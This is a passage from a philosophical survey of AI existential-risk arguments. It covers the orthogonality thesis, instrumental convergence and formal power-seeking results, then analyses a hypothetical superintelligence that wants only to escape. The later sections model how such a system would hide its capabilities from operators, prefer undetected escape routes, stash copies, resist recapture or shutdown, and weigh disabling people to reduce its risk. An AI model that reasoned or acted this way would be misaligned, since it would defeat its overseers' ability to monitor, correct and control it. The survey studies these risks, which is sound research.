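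### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the kind that people have but more of it, whereas the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal.

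Müller and Cannon use games to show the difference. A superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond the board and threatens nobody. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro has imagined one that becomes dangerous because it works out that more computers and a secure electricity supply would improve its play. To reach that conclusion, it has to step outside the "frame" of the chessboard and consider what else might be relevant. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can realise that it won't win if somebody turns it off, it should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning.

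A machine with intelligence broad enough to make it dangerous also seems able to question its goal. Müller and Cannon consider the reply that no goal is better than any other, so the machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting. They say that anyone who relies on this reply should state it openly and defend it, and that writers on AI risk have not done so. They also accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that they may have missed a better version of the argument.

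Their examples of stepping outside a frame support their argument less than they seem to. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to the commander of an army, who keeps redefining the problem and may lose a battle on purpose. But the commander loses the battle to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, but she does so because she already wanted the child to enjoy the game. In both cases someone gives up a smaller goal for a larger one, while the escape-only system has no goal larger than escape.

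### Reflecting without revising

Häggström makes a similar point in his reply. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal, though he thinks it an open question how often it would do so. But he disputes that reflection would lead it to change the goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. The exceptions are strategic, such as when a more powerful machine threatens it.

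He also points out that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine could mean either that the machine can consider it or that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. But greater intelligence makes some false propositions harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list includes the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the proposition is false, and a machine that cares only about Go will see that. If "utility" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as fewer breaches of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still do it, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

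People sometimes change their deepest goals, so any defence of the thesis has to explain why a machine would be different. Häggström suggests that people are confused about what they want and try one purpose after another until something feels right. A machine with a clear view of its own goal wouldn't need to. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive, like those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason their way out of. Neither explanation is fully satisfying, because hunger strikers overrule the drive for food, and a trained machine may have no clearer view of its goals than we have of ours, although the escape-only system is assumed to have one clear goal.

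That assumption may obscure part of the disagreement. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't apply some more fundamental measure of value and give up making paperclips. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the moral realist denies.

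He also raises a middle possibility, close to the convergence that Armstrong thought very unlikely. As a machine reflects, its final goal might drift and then settle into one of a moderate number of stable goals. Nobody knows whether "be outside" would be one of them.

### Whether learning to think means learning to care

The objection can also be based on how minds develop, rather than on a finished mind examining its goal. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations, such as harm. If so, removing the ethics from a highly intelligent system would seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

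Most of Railton's evidence is about children. Infants depend on the people around them, so they have to learn to predict what those people will do, and they gradually work out what others want and believe. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task even when no one has promised them a reward. At three or four, children in various cultures resist rules they consider harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority. Infants also have to trust people before they have evidence that it is safe, because they can only get that evidence by relying on someone. He thinks that much of human intelligence depends on this willingness to cooperate. Two-year-old children are reportedly about as good at solving problems alone as chimpanzees of the same age, but they can also join in a shared task and divide the rewards.

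Railton cites research that finds serious deficits in psychopaths' attention, impulse control and ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves, although films often portray them as brilliant and controlled. He concedes that manipulative, "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that they succeed by exploiting a community that more trusting people maintain. He doubts that they could build one as effective at gaining knowledge.

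Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still not care about doing it. He adds that Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so Railton's argument bears mainly on how likely an immoral one is.

This addresses only the ability to recognise harm. Railton defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a capacity both to detect ethically relevant features and to respond to them appropriately. If a mind couldn't become highly intelligent without learning to respond in this way, some moral motivation would come with the intelligence. Dung himself says an opponent would have to show that certain final goals are a precondition for having or learning certain abilities.

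Railton's evidence doesn't show this for machines, because it comes from creatures that are weak when young and need one another throughout their lives. His discussion of Machiavellians suggests that once a trusting community has produced knowledge, someone who doesn't share its trust can still use it, and a machine that learns from human writing is in much the same position. Railton also expects superintelligent machines to see that people are more valuable as partners "than as peons or fodder". That is a reason to cooperate for as long as cooperation is useful. A system that wanted only to escape could accept it completely and cooperate well until it had a chance to escape.

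### The evolutionary objection

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence has never been separate from values, because the two evolved together in living things as aids to survival. He borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal mechanism that rejects a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Animals also perceive selectively, noticing dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the background, so their values determine what they learn about.

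Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs such filters, because nothing could examine every possibility. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 sequences to consider, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine devoted to making paperclips would face a far worse problem, because it would have to work out how termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and everything else might affect production, and it would never finish. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. They absorb human values along with human knowledge as they learn, so he concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

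For this to count against single-minded machines, Heylighen would need to show that the filters must contain values beyond the machine's own goal. Chess suggests that they don't have to. AlphaZero has learned which positions are promising, so it doesn't need to play through 4 × 10^88 games, and this knowledge serves the single goal of winning. An escape-only system would need many similar rules of thumb, about which software is out of date and which operators are lonely, but it could have them all without caring about the operators. It also wouldn't need the best possible plan, only one that worked.

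He would also need to show that what holds for evolved minds holds for trained ones, and his own account of AI makes this difficult. He says that AI systems have no inherent values because evolution has not shaped them to survive, and that their only preferences come from their training and their users. If so, different training could presumably give them different preferences. He argues that forcing a model to pursue one goal would make it less flexible and less creative. That may well be true, but such a model would still be possible.

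Another problem with the claim about language models is that a model may imitate values without reliably acting on them. Heylighen says that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. But he also says that developers need to build in safeguards, since a model trying to save a user's job might find material to blackmail the user's boss. If training made every immoral step implausible, those safeguards would be unnecessary.

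### What could change an escape-only system

Suppose somebody has already built the escape-only system. If Parfit was right about Tuesdays, its goal may be irrational, but that gives the machine no new reason to drop it. If Müller and Cannon are right, the machine can ask whether being outside is worthwhile, but to reject its goal it would still need a standard by which the answer could be "no" and a motive to act on that answer. Railton's and Heylighen's arguments are about how intelligent minds come to exist. If sound, they make it less likely that anyone could build this machine, or that it would be very capable, but they give the finished machine no reason to change.

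If the full moral realist argument is correct, a superintelligence would have a motive to reject its goal of escaping, provided that moral knowledge motivates it strongly enough to outweigh that goal. Even then, it might still want to escape, because a pointless goal isn't necessarily wrong. People who build ships in bottles, for example, do nothing immoral. The machine might keep its goal but refuse to harm anyone to achieve it, perhaps by asking for permission to leave. It would then care about something besides escaping, so it would no longer be an escape-only system.

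If a superintelligence rejected escape as a pointless goal, it might come to care about something that people would not like and that would do more damage. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed this morality would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not the best arrangement for this, so it would kill everyone.

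A vague goal could also change even if moral facts played no part. Petersen argues that an agent can, in one sense, learn a final goal by working out what an unclear goal amounts to. In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Perhaps he always wanted to be happy but had been wrong about what that involved. A machine with a precise test for being outside would have nothing similar to work out, but one that wanted something like "freedom" would, and it might come to understand freedom as having little to do with its location.

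A superintelligence might not interpret its goal well. Petersen warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent adjusts what it wants to fit what it has, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are probably sour. A confined machine with a vague enough idea of freedom might conclude that it was already free.

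## Why harmless-sounding goals are said to lead to seizing resources

The case that a superintelligence would be dangerous rests on instrumental convergence as well as the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to want almost anything, including to count sand, and a machine that only sat on a beach counting sand would harm nobody. Instrumental convergence, according to Bostrom, means that some things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

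Bostrom built on *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from tampering, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist, when the agent only has to work out that these things are useful.

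Omohundro also expected machines to become more consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles forever without getting anywhere better. A machine that could inspect its own design would try to remove such faults before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is less sure that it would remove them all, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever swindler loses little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

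### Survival, technology and resources

Omohundro argued for the survival drive using a chess-playing robot because chess sounds innocent. The robot is much like Chin's program that resists being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the reasoning, although it had infuriated some people in his audiences.

Bostrom adds that an agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends some way into the future and it can help achieve that goal by still being there. A machine that knew someone else would finish the job just as well would have little reason of this kind to stay alive. Survival also needn't mean the survival of a particular computer. A program that can copy itself might readily let one copy go if another would carry on with the same goal.

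Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. An agent that counts grains of sand, for example, would benefit from replacing its tweezers with a camera. But new technology takes resources to develop and learn, and whether it counts as better depends on whose goals are considered. Mechanical looms made cloth production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them because the looms made their skills worthless. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have the most to gain from new technology, since it could use it to reshape the world as it liked. Even then, it might not develop inventions it foresaw no use for.

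Almost any project goes better with more matter, energy, space and time. Omohundro adds that an agent with a goal like winning at chess has no built-in concern for whoever gets hurt while it collects these resources. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would want more than just enough computers to run on, even though it might not share the desire for comfort or status that often leads people to pile up wealth. With advanced technology, it could turn spare matter into faster computers, backup systems or defences, and there is no obvious point at which it would have enough of these.

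Expansion would also take less effort. If the machine could build one spacecraft that made copies of itself wherever it landed, it could settle a large part of the observable universe with only the effort of building the first, so even a star of very little value to it might be worth taking. Bostrom argues that even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better ways of running that planet and to build stronger defences around it. He makes the same argument about the machine that wants 32 paperclips.

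A machine might not think expansion worth the effort if it lacked easy ways to gather resources or turn them into something useful, or if equally powerful rivals had already taken everything within reach. Bostrom also warns that although we can use convergence to predict what a superintelligence would try to gain, we can predict little about how it would do so, because it might think of methods that no person would.

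In this account, the machine harms people because they might interfere with it and because they are made of matter it could use. A machine that wanted to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, but it would destroy them if it came to expect more digits that way.

*If Anyone Builds It* takes this much further. It describes a superintelligence with perhaps millions of strange preferences, none of which it could best satisfy while people were alive, happy and free. Such a machine would favour fast, reliable plans that left few decisions to anyone else. It might hide copies of itself, for example in a solar-powered trailer in the desert, and build factories that didn't depend on people. It would also hurry, because people might otherwise build a second superintelligence that it would have to share the universe with or might lose to.

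Each step seems plausible for a machine with a preference that more resources could always satisfy further. The online material mentions such "open-ended" preferences, but it also says the machine would seek survival and control almost regardless of its goal. This broader claim needs more support than a description of what a clever machine might do, and several researchers have tried to support it mathematically.

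### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, contains the best-known result. A small decision tree illustrates it. An agent can let its operators switch it off, or it can stay on and then choose between a red room and a blue room. It is rewarded only for where it ends up. Suppose the rewards for the three final states are 1, 2 and 3, which can be assigned in six ways.

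| Off | Red room | Blue room | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because two of the three end states lie on that branch, even though none of these agents values staying on for its own sake. If there were 99 rooms and every end state had a different reward, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

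The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the general version, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from a given position if nobody yet knew what it wanted. In the small tree, ignoring discounting,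 the average reward is 2 after switching off and about 2.67 for an agent that stays on and picks the better room.

Turner and colleagues prove two results that hold under most reward functions. First, a state gives the agent at least as much power as another if the paths open from it include a relabelled copy of all the paths open from the other. Second, if two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way, and the first region contains a relabelled copy of the second, then entering the first is at least as likely to be the best choice. "Most" here means that, whatever one believes about the rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour the first option as favour the second. Models of this kind usually represent being switched off as a single state that leads nowhere else, so avoiding it tends to be the best choice.

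The theorem assumes that the agent always acts optimally and wants to maximize a discounted sum of rewards for visiting states. Its conclusion is also much weaker than a prediction of takeover. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from it to conjecture that agents who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner has since come to doubt that we can learn much about real systems from such results. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a statement of an agent's goals. In training, a reward mostly controls how strongly each example changes the network, which doesn't by itself determine what the network learns to pursue. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that there was no good argument that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone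 setting them a large-scale task. He was more worried about people turning these models into agents and giving them such tasks, and about misuse by governments.

### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the states. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. In the small tree, for example, replacing "off" with three kinds of dream would give five end states. If all the rewards differ, the best end state is in Dreamland in three cases out of five, so the same theorem now implies that an agent will usually do best by going to sleep. If machines behaved this way, people could make them safe by offering them Dreamland.

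A defender would probably answer that a sensible agent sees little difference between one dream and another, but can do really different things if it stays on. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it relies on an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need few such assumptions.

Thorstad also asks why it should matter what an agent would do if someone reshuffled its rewards. The agent in the first row of the table wants to be switched off and will act on that, even though four of the six arrangements would have made it stay on. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, or add blackmail and murder to his options to create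 many more arrangements in which he is a criminal, but this wouldn't make him any more likely to have become one.

The comparison is fair if training shapes a machine's goals about as reliably as Thorstad's upbringing shaped his. He thinks even a very imperfect capacity for moral learning would be enough to make a superintelligence prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. *If Anyone Builds It* assumes instead that current methods could produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers can hardly predict. Counting end states can't settle this disagreement because it is about training.

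### Whether power is a common means

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask how a rational agent would behave if its desires were selected at random. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that the agent would lean towards certain kinds of choice, including those that keep its options open, but would not be sure to make them. As Thorstad reports, however, Gallow doubts that this would lead an agent to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents may offer fewer options. He also points out that an agent can lean towards having options without trying to make them as secure as possible.

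*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, offers a partial reply. Its argument about the direction of the incentive starts from premises about the system's persistence and doesn't average over possible goals, so doubts about how to choose that average don't apply to it. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what a system will do, since a chess robot, for example, may have some reason to resist being switched off and a stronger reason not to.

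Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney (2025), gives a fuller defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance and none ruled out. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that if one situation offers everything another does and something more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation improves on the second in every direction, as having a general-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead.

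Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If "power" just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, every agent has a reason to want it. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also imply an agent will take a small enough risk to gain power in every respect.

Few real choices are so clear-cut, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving equal chances of the other three, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. If it thinks three outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, ruling out the worthless one gives it an expected utility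 of 1, against 5/6 for the alternative. If it thinks only one outcome is any good, ruling out a bad one gives it 1/3, while raising the probability of the good one gives it 1/2. Which choice gives the agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it considers good.

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues for abandoning the concept. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction about the world, and suspects that no definition can fix this. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo argues, the concept predicts the behaviour of AI systems badly, and belief in it may do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic sentiment. Arepo, who also wrote *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, admits to not being an expert and describes the post as a work in progress.

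"Incoherent" seems too strong, because Tarsney's definitions are precise enough to use in proofs. The complaint about prediction is better founded. His results don't cover many of the choices real agents face, and anyone who wants to say more has to make assumptions about what those agents want.

### More power and enough power

Thorstad's main criticism concerns how much power the argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it. The argument also needs many agents to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence shows this. Hardly anyone who wants a salary also wants to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with plenty of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even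 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Writers who want to close this gap usually argue that developers will fail to give machines the goals they intended. Thorstad agrees that small failures are likely, but a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea wouldn't threaten anyone. To be dangerous, the failure would have to be drastic, as in Russell's story of a system that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer is decent evidence that such models understand what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of how an agent with the power to carry it out would act.

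The bank example works because Thorstad has other values that hold him back. Neither the machine described in *If Anyone Builds It*, which has many preferences but no concern for people, nor a system that wants only to escape would have scruples about robbing a bank. Only its own goals, and the drawbacks and risks of seeking more power, could limit how much either system took.

Those limits could still be tight. Tarsney thinks that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do very well without it or gaining it would require a very great sacrifice. In a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for nearly absolute power, he thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. Brad Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could also leave a model with a tendency to seek power that serves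 no sensible plan. If the model were good at hacking and bad at strategy, it might do serious damage in an attempt to gain power that was bound to fail.

An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses any. This stops being true once people want different things and won't give way, as when a machine wants to stay outside and its operators want it back. But even then, the machine might keep its freedom by hiding a spare copy of itself in a rented data centre. That would take far less power than making sure nobody on Earth could ever recapture it.

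## What a superintelligence that wanted only to escape would do

How dangerous a superintelligence that wanted only to escape would be depends on exactly what it wanted. If it could keep its freedom by hiding one spare copy, it would be far less dangerous than if it had to make sure nobody could ever recapture it. Hardly anyone has written about a system with this goal. The closest work is about machines that want to make a fixed number of paperclips or to shut down, so conclusions about escape are mostly inferences from that work.

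A wish to escape could mean at least four things:

| Goal | Utility |
|---|---|
| Get out once | 1 if it is ever outside, however briefly, and 0 if not |
| Get out by a deadline | 1 if it is outside at some moment before midnight on a given Friday, and 0 if not |
| Stay out as long as possible | 1 point for every year it spends outside |
| Be free of every constraint | more points the fewer things limit what it can do |

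All four machines would be dangerous to anyone in the way of their escape. Once outside, a machine that only wanted to get out once, or by a deadline, would have little reason to harm anyone unless it doubted that it had escaped. A machine that wanted to stay out, or to be free of every constraint, would have a lasting conflict with the people who wanted it back.

### Before and during the escape

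The four machines would behave much alike while confined. Each would have a reason to seem harmless, and perhaps to seem less capable than it was. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the motive to seem less capable. Suppose that highly capable AIs are fairly rare and that people would halt one if they recognised it. Such an AI does better by hiding its ability whenever it loses less than (1 − η)*V* by doing so, where *V* is what it gains if people let it continue and η is the probability that they detect the deception.

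The same reasoning seems to apply to escape. Suppose the operators would tighten security if they knew what the machine could do, cutting its chance of getting out from 0.7 to 0.2. *V* is then 0.5. If they would detect the concealment 40 per cent of the time, hiding adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the machine's chance of escaping, a large part of the total. Mohseni adds that a well-meaning machine would also hide its ability if it valued its own continuation, so operators who caught a machine doing this couldn't conclude that it was hostile.

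On Friday afternoon, the machine with a deadline would prefer a 10 per cent chance of escaping that evening to a near certainty of escaping on Saturday. Its hurry might help its operators, because a rushed attempt is more likely to fail where they can see it. The other machines could wait for years if waiting improved their chances.

A superintelligence that wanted only to escape would not count harm to people as a reason against a plan. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that to conclude that machines would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause a catastrophe, we have to assume that they place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh it. Thorstad considers this a strong assumption that needs its own defence. But a system that wants only to escape places no final value on human welfare by definition, so the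 objection gives no reassurance here, though it makes most machines less worrying.

Even so, the escape itself might do little harm. The machine gains nothing by hurting people who aren't in its way, and nobody would be if the operators let it out.

### Getting out once

A machine that wanted to get out once might keep working after it had escaped, as Bostrom's example of a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips suggests. The paperclip machine could go on checking its work and correcting any mistakes. He adds that each batch of tests would be worth much less than the one before, but the machine would carry on unless some other action had a higher expected utility.

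*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) calls this behaviour "entrenchment" and traces it to three assumptions: the machine maximises expected utility, it never becomes completely certain of anything that could have been otherwise, and it gets its utility from having reached the goal, with nothing subtracted for going too far. The thought experiment assumes the first and third for a machine that wants to get out once, and a careful reasoner would probably satisfy the second.

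An escaped machine might suspect that the network it had reached was part of a larger test environment, and that its operators were still watching from outside. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might take seriously the idea that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. This doubt could be harder to settle than a doubt about the number of paperclips, which a machine can check by counting again, because a good enough imitation of the outside world would pass every test the machine tried.

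Suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that it has been outside. Looking again can't change whether it has. The benefit comes from correcting a failure, if there was one. Say that with more computers it could discover a failed escape and put it right nine times out of ten. Its chance of getting out at some point then rises to

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999.

A person would weigh the gain of 0.009 against the expense, the trouble and the risk to others, and would probably stop. This machine's utility function includes none of those things, so it would take the computers unless another action offered more, even if a hospital was using them.

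A penalty for using resources would change this. If the utility function subtracts 0.001 for each round of checking, the first round is still worthwhile. A second round of the same quality would raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of only 0.0009, so the machine would stop. The designers would have to build this penalty into the goal, because losses to other people don't otherwise affect the machine's calculation. They would also have to choose the right penalty, since one for using computers wouldn't discourage a plan that used very few computers and did a lot of damage.

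The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an economy in which the strong can seize whatever the weak own. In his model, an AI stronger than everyone else takes everything if it still benefits from the last unit of resources. If it can use only part of the total, people keep the rest. An AI that wanted only to escape would seem to need very little, but it could end up needing everything if it endlessly checked that it had succeeded.

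Another possible design would settle for less than the maximum. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a machine that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips and is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. An escape-only machine with a target of 90 per cent certainty could have stopped before the extra checking began. But the target doesn't forbid it from doing more, and it might also rewrite itself as a maximiser.

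The machine wouldn't mind recapture in itself, because its operators can't change the fact that it has been outside. It would lose only the chance to correct a failed escape. It might still resist for the sake of that 0.009, but its operators might be able to satisfy it by letting it run its checks.

Now suppose that the machine does become certain. Every future it can bring about has a utility of 1, so every action has an expected utility of 1, and the rule "take the action with the highest expected utility" no longer favors any action. The machine might shut itself down, sit idle, carry on with its last plan or choose at random, depending on details such as which option its program lists first. Predicting that a satisfied machine would be peaceful, or that it would keep expanding, therefore requires an assumption beyond the theory.

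A machine could become certain by accident. The usual format for numbers in a computer can't distinguish 1 − 10^−17 from 1, so a machine that stored its confidence that way would eventually round it up to 1. A better-designed machine would store the probability of failure instead, and could keep doubting for much longer. A machine might also remove its doubts by tampering with its own evidence, which would change the machine but not its location.

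### Getting out by a deadline

Goldstein and Robinson suggest that goals with a date attached, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, may be particularly resistant to entrenchment. Once the date has passed, nothing the machine does can affect whether it succeeded. If a system wanted only to escape by midnight on Friday, its operators would only have to hold it until then, because afterwards it would have no reason to leave.

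They add that a machine might be unsure what time it is. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that it got out and 99.9 per cent sure that Friday is over. Further effort can help only if it is wrong about both. If the two doubts are independent, the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. A machine with nothing else to care about might still act on such a small gain, but a very small penalty for using resources would stop it. Its doubt about the date should also shrink over time.

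A deadline only limits how long the machine has to do harm. In a few minutes it could probably do little, but a superintelligence with a year would have plenty of time, and would grow less careful about attracting attention as the year ran out.

Making the machine impatient wouldn't have the same effect. Many models of decision-making give less weight to later events, and Bostrom explains why a machine that did this might still pursue distant projects. Suppose it gives events fifty years away a hundredth of their normal weight. A project that will then use 1 unit of resources and soon afterwards return 2 now counts as a loss of 0.01 and a gain of 0.02, so the machine still plans to go ahead. Impatience does discourage projects that use a lot of resources now and bring benefits much later, and Bostrom gives it as one reason why a superintelligence might not develop some technologies.

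### Staying outside

A machine that wants to stay outside has to consider its risk of recapture in every future year. If that risk is 1 per cent a year and independent from year to year, the machine's chance of staying outside for a century is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent raises this to 0.9999^100, or about 0.99.

| Yearly risk of recapture | Chance of 100 years outside | Average time outside |
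|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 10,000 years |
| 0.001% | 0.999 | 100,000 years |

The machine wants to stay out as long as possible, so it cares about the average time it stays out, and every tenfold cut in the risk makes that average ten times as long. It would therefore always have a strong reason to reduce the risk further. If it only wanted to last a century, it would gain very little from the final row.

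People would be the main source of the risk, at least at first. A flood or a faulty chip might destroy a copy of the machine, but only someone with a motive would hunt for every copy and put the machine back in its box. Suppose people account for 0.99 percentage points of the 1 per cent annual risk and accidents for the other 0.01. By disabling people, the machine would extend its average time outside from 100 years to 10,000. This incentive is the strongest reason to think an escape-only system would be dangerous after it got out. The machine would have it even without malice or any wish for land or metal, because it wants the very thing its operators want to prevent.

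The machine could disable people without killing them. Taking away their ability to find it, or to build another AI that could, would be enough. *The Veto Variable* compares four ways for a machine to respond to people's power to intervene: accept it, become indispensable, influence people to be less inclined to use it, or remove it. A failed attempt to remove that power is more likely than anything else to provoke the intervention the machine was trying to prevent.

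How much this would deter the machine depends on its alternatives. Suppose that a failed attempt to disable people means immediate recapture. If the machine does nothing, it can expect 100 years outside. If it makes an attempt that works with probability *q*, it can expect *q* × 10,000 years, so it would make the attempt if the chance of success were above 1 per cent. If it had a hiding place that cut its yearly risk to 0.02 per cent, it could expect an average of 5,000 years there, and the attempt would have to work more than half the time to be worth making. A machine that cared only about lasting a century would have a 98 per cent chance of doing so in its hiding place, and would attack only if it was about 99 per cent sure of success.

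So people might be safer if the machine could hide well, although they would hardly want to help it hide. Hiding wouldn't keep them safe permanently, because the machine could use the time to become stronger and attack once its chances had improved.

The wish to stay out would also affect how the machine left. One route might work with probability 0.7 but alert the operators, leaving a 1 per cent yearly risk of recapture. Another might work with probability 0.5 but go unnoticed, leaving a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. A machine that wanted only to get out once would take the first route, but one that wanted to stay out would take the second, because it would expect 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 years of freedom from it and only 0.7 × 100 = 70 from the first. Its operators might not find out it had left for a long time, if ever.

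*The Veto Variable* points out that a machine that removed humanity would also lose the electricity, hardware and maintenance that people supply, and that this loss could be greater than the gain. If its computers then had a 5 per cent chance of failing for good each year, it could expect to last only about 20 years. A sensible machine would therefore leave people alone until it could run its own power stations and make its own spare parts. Mohseni expects this dependence to fade as AI becomes more capable, and gives the example of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

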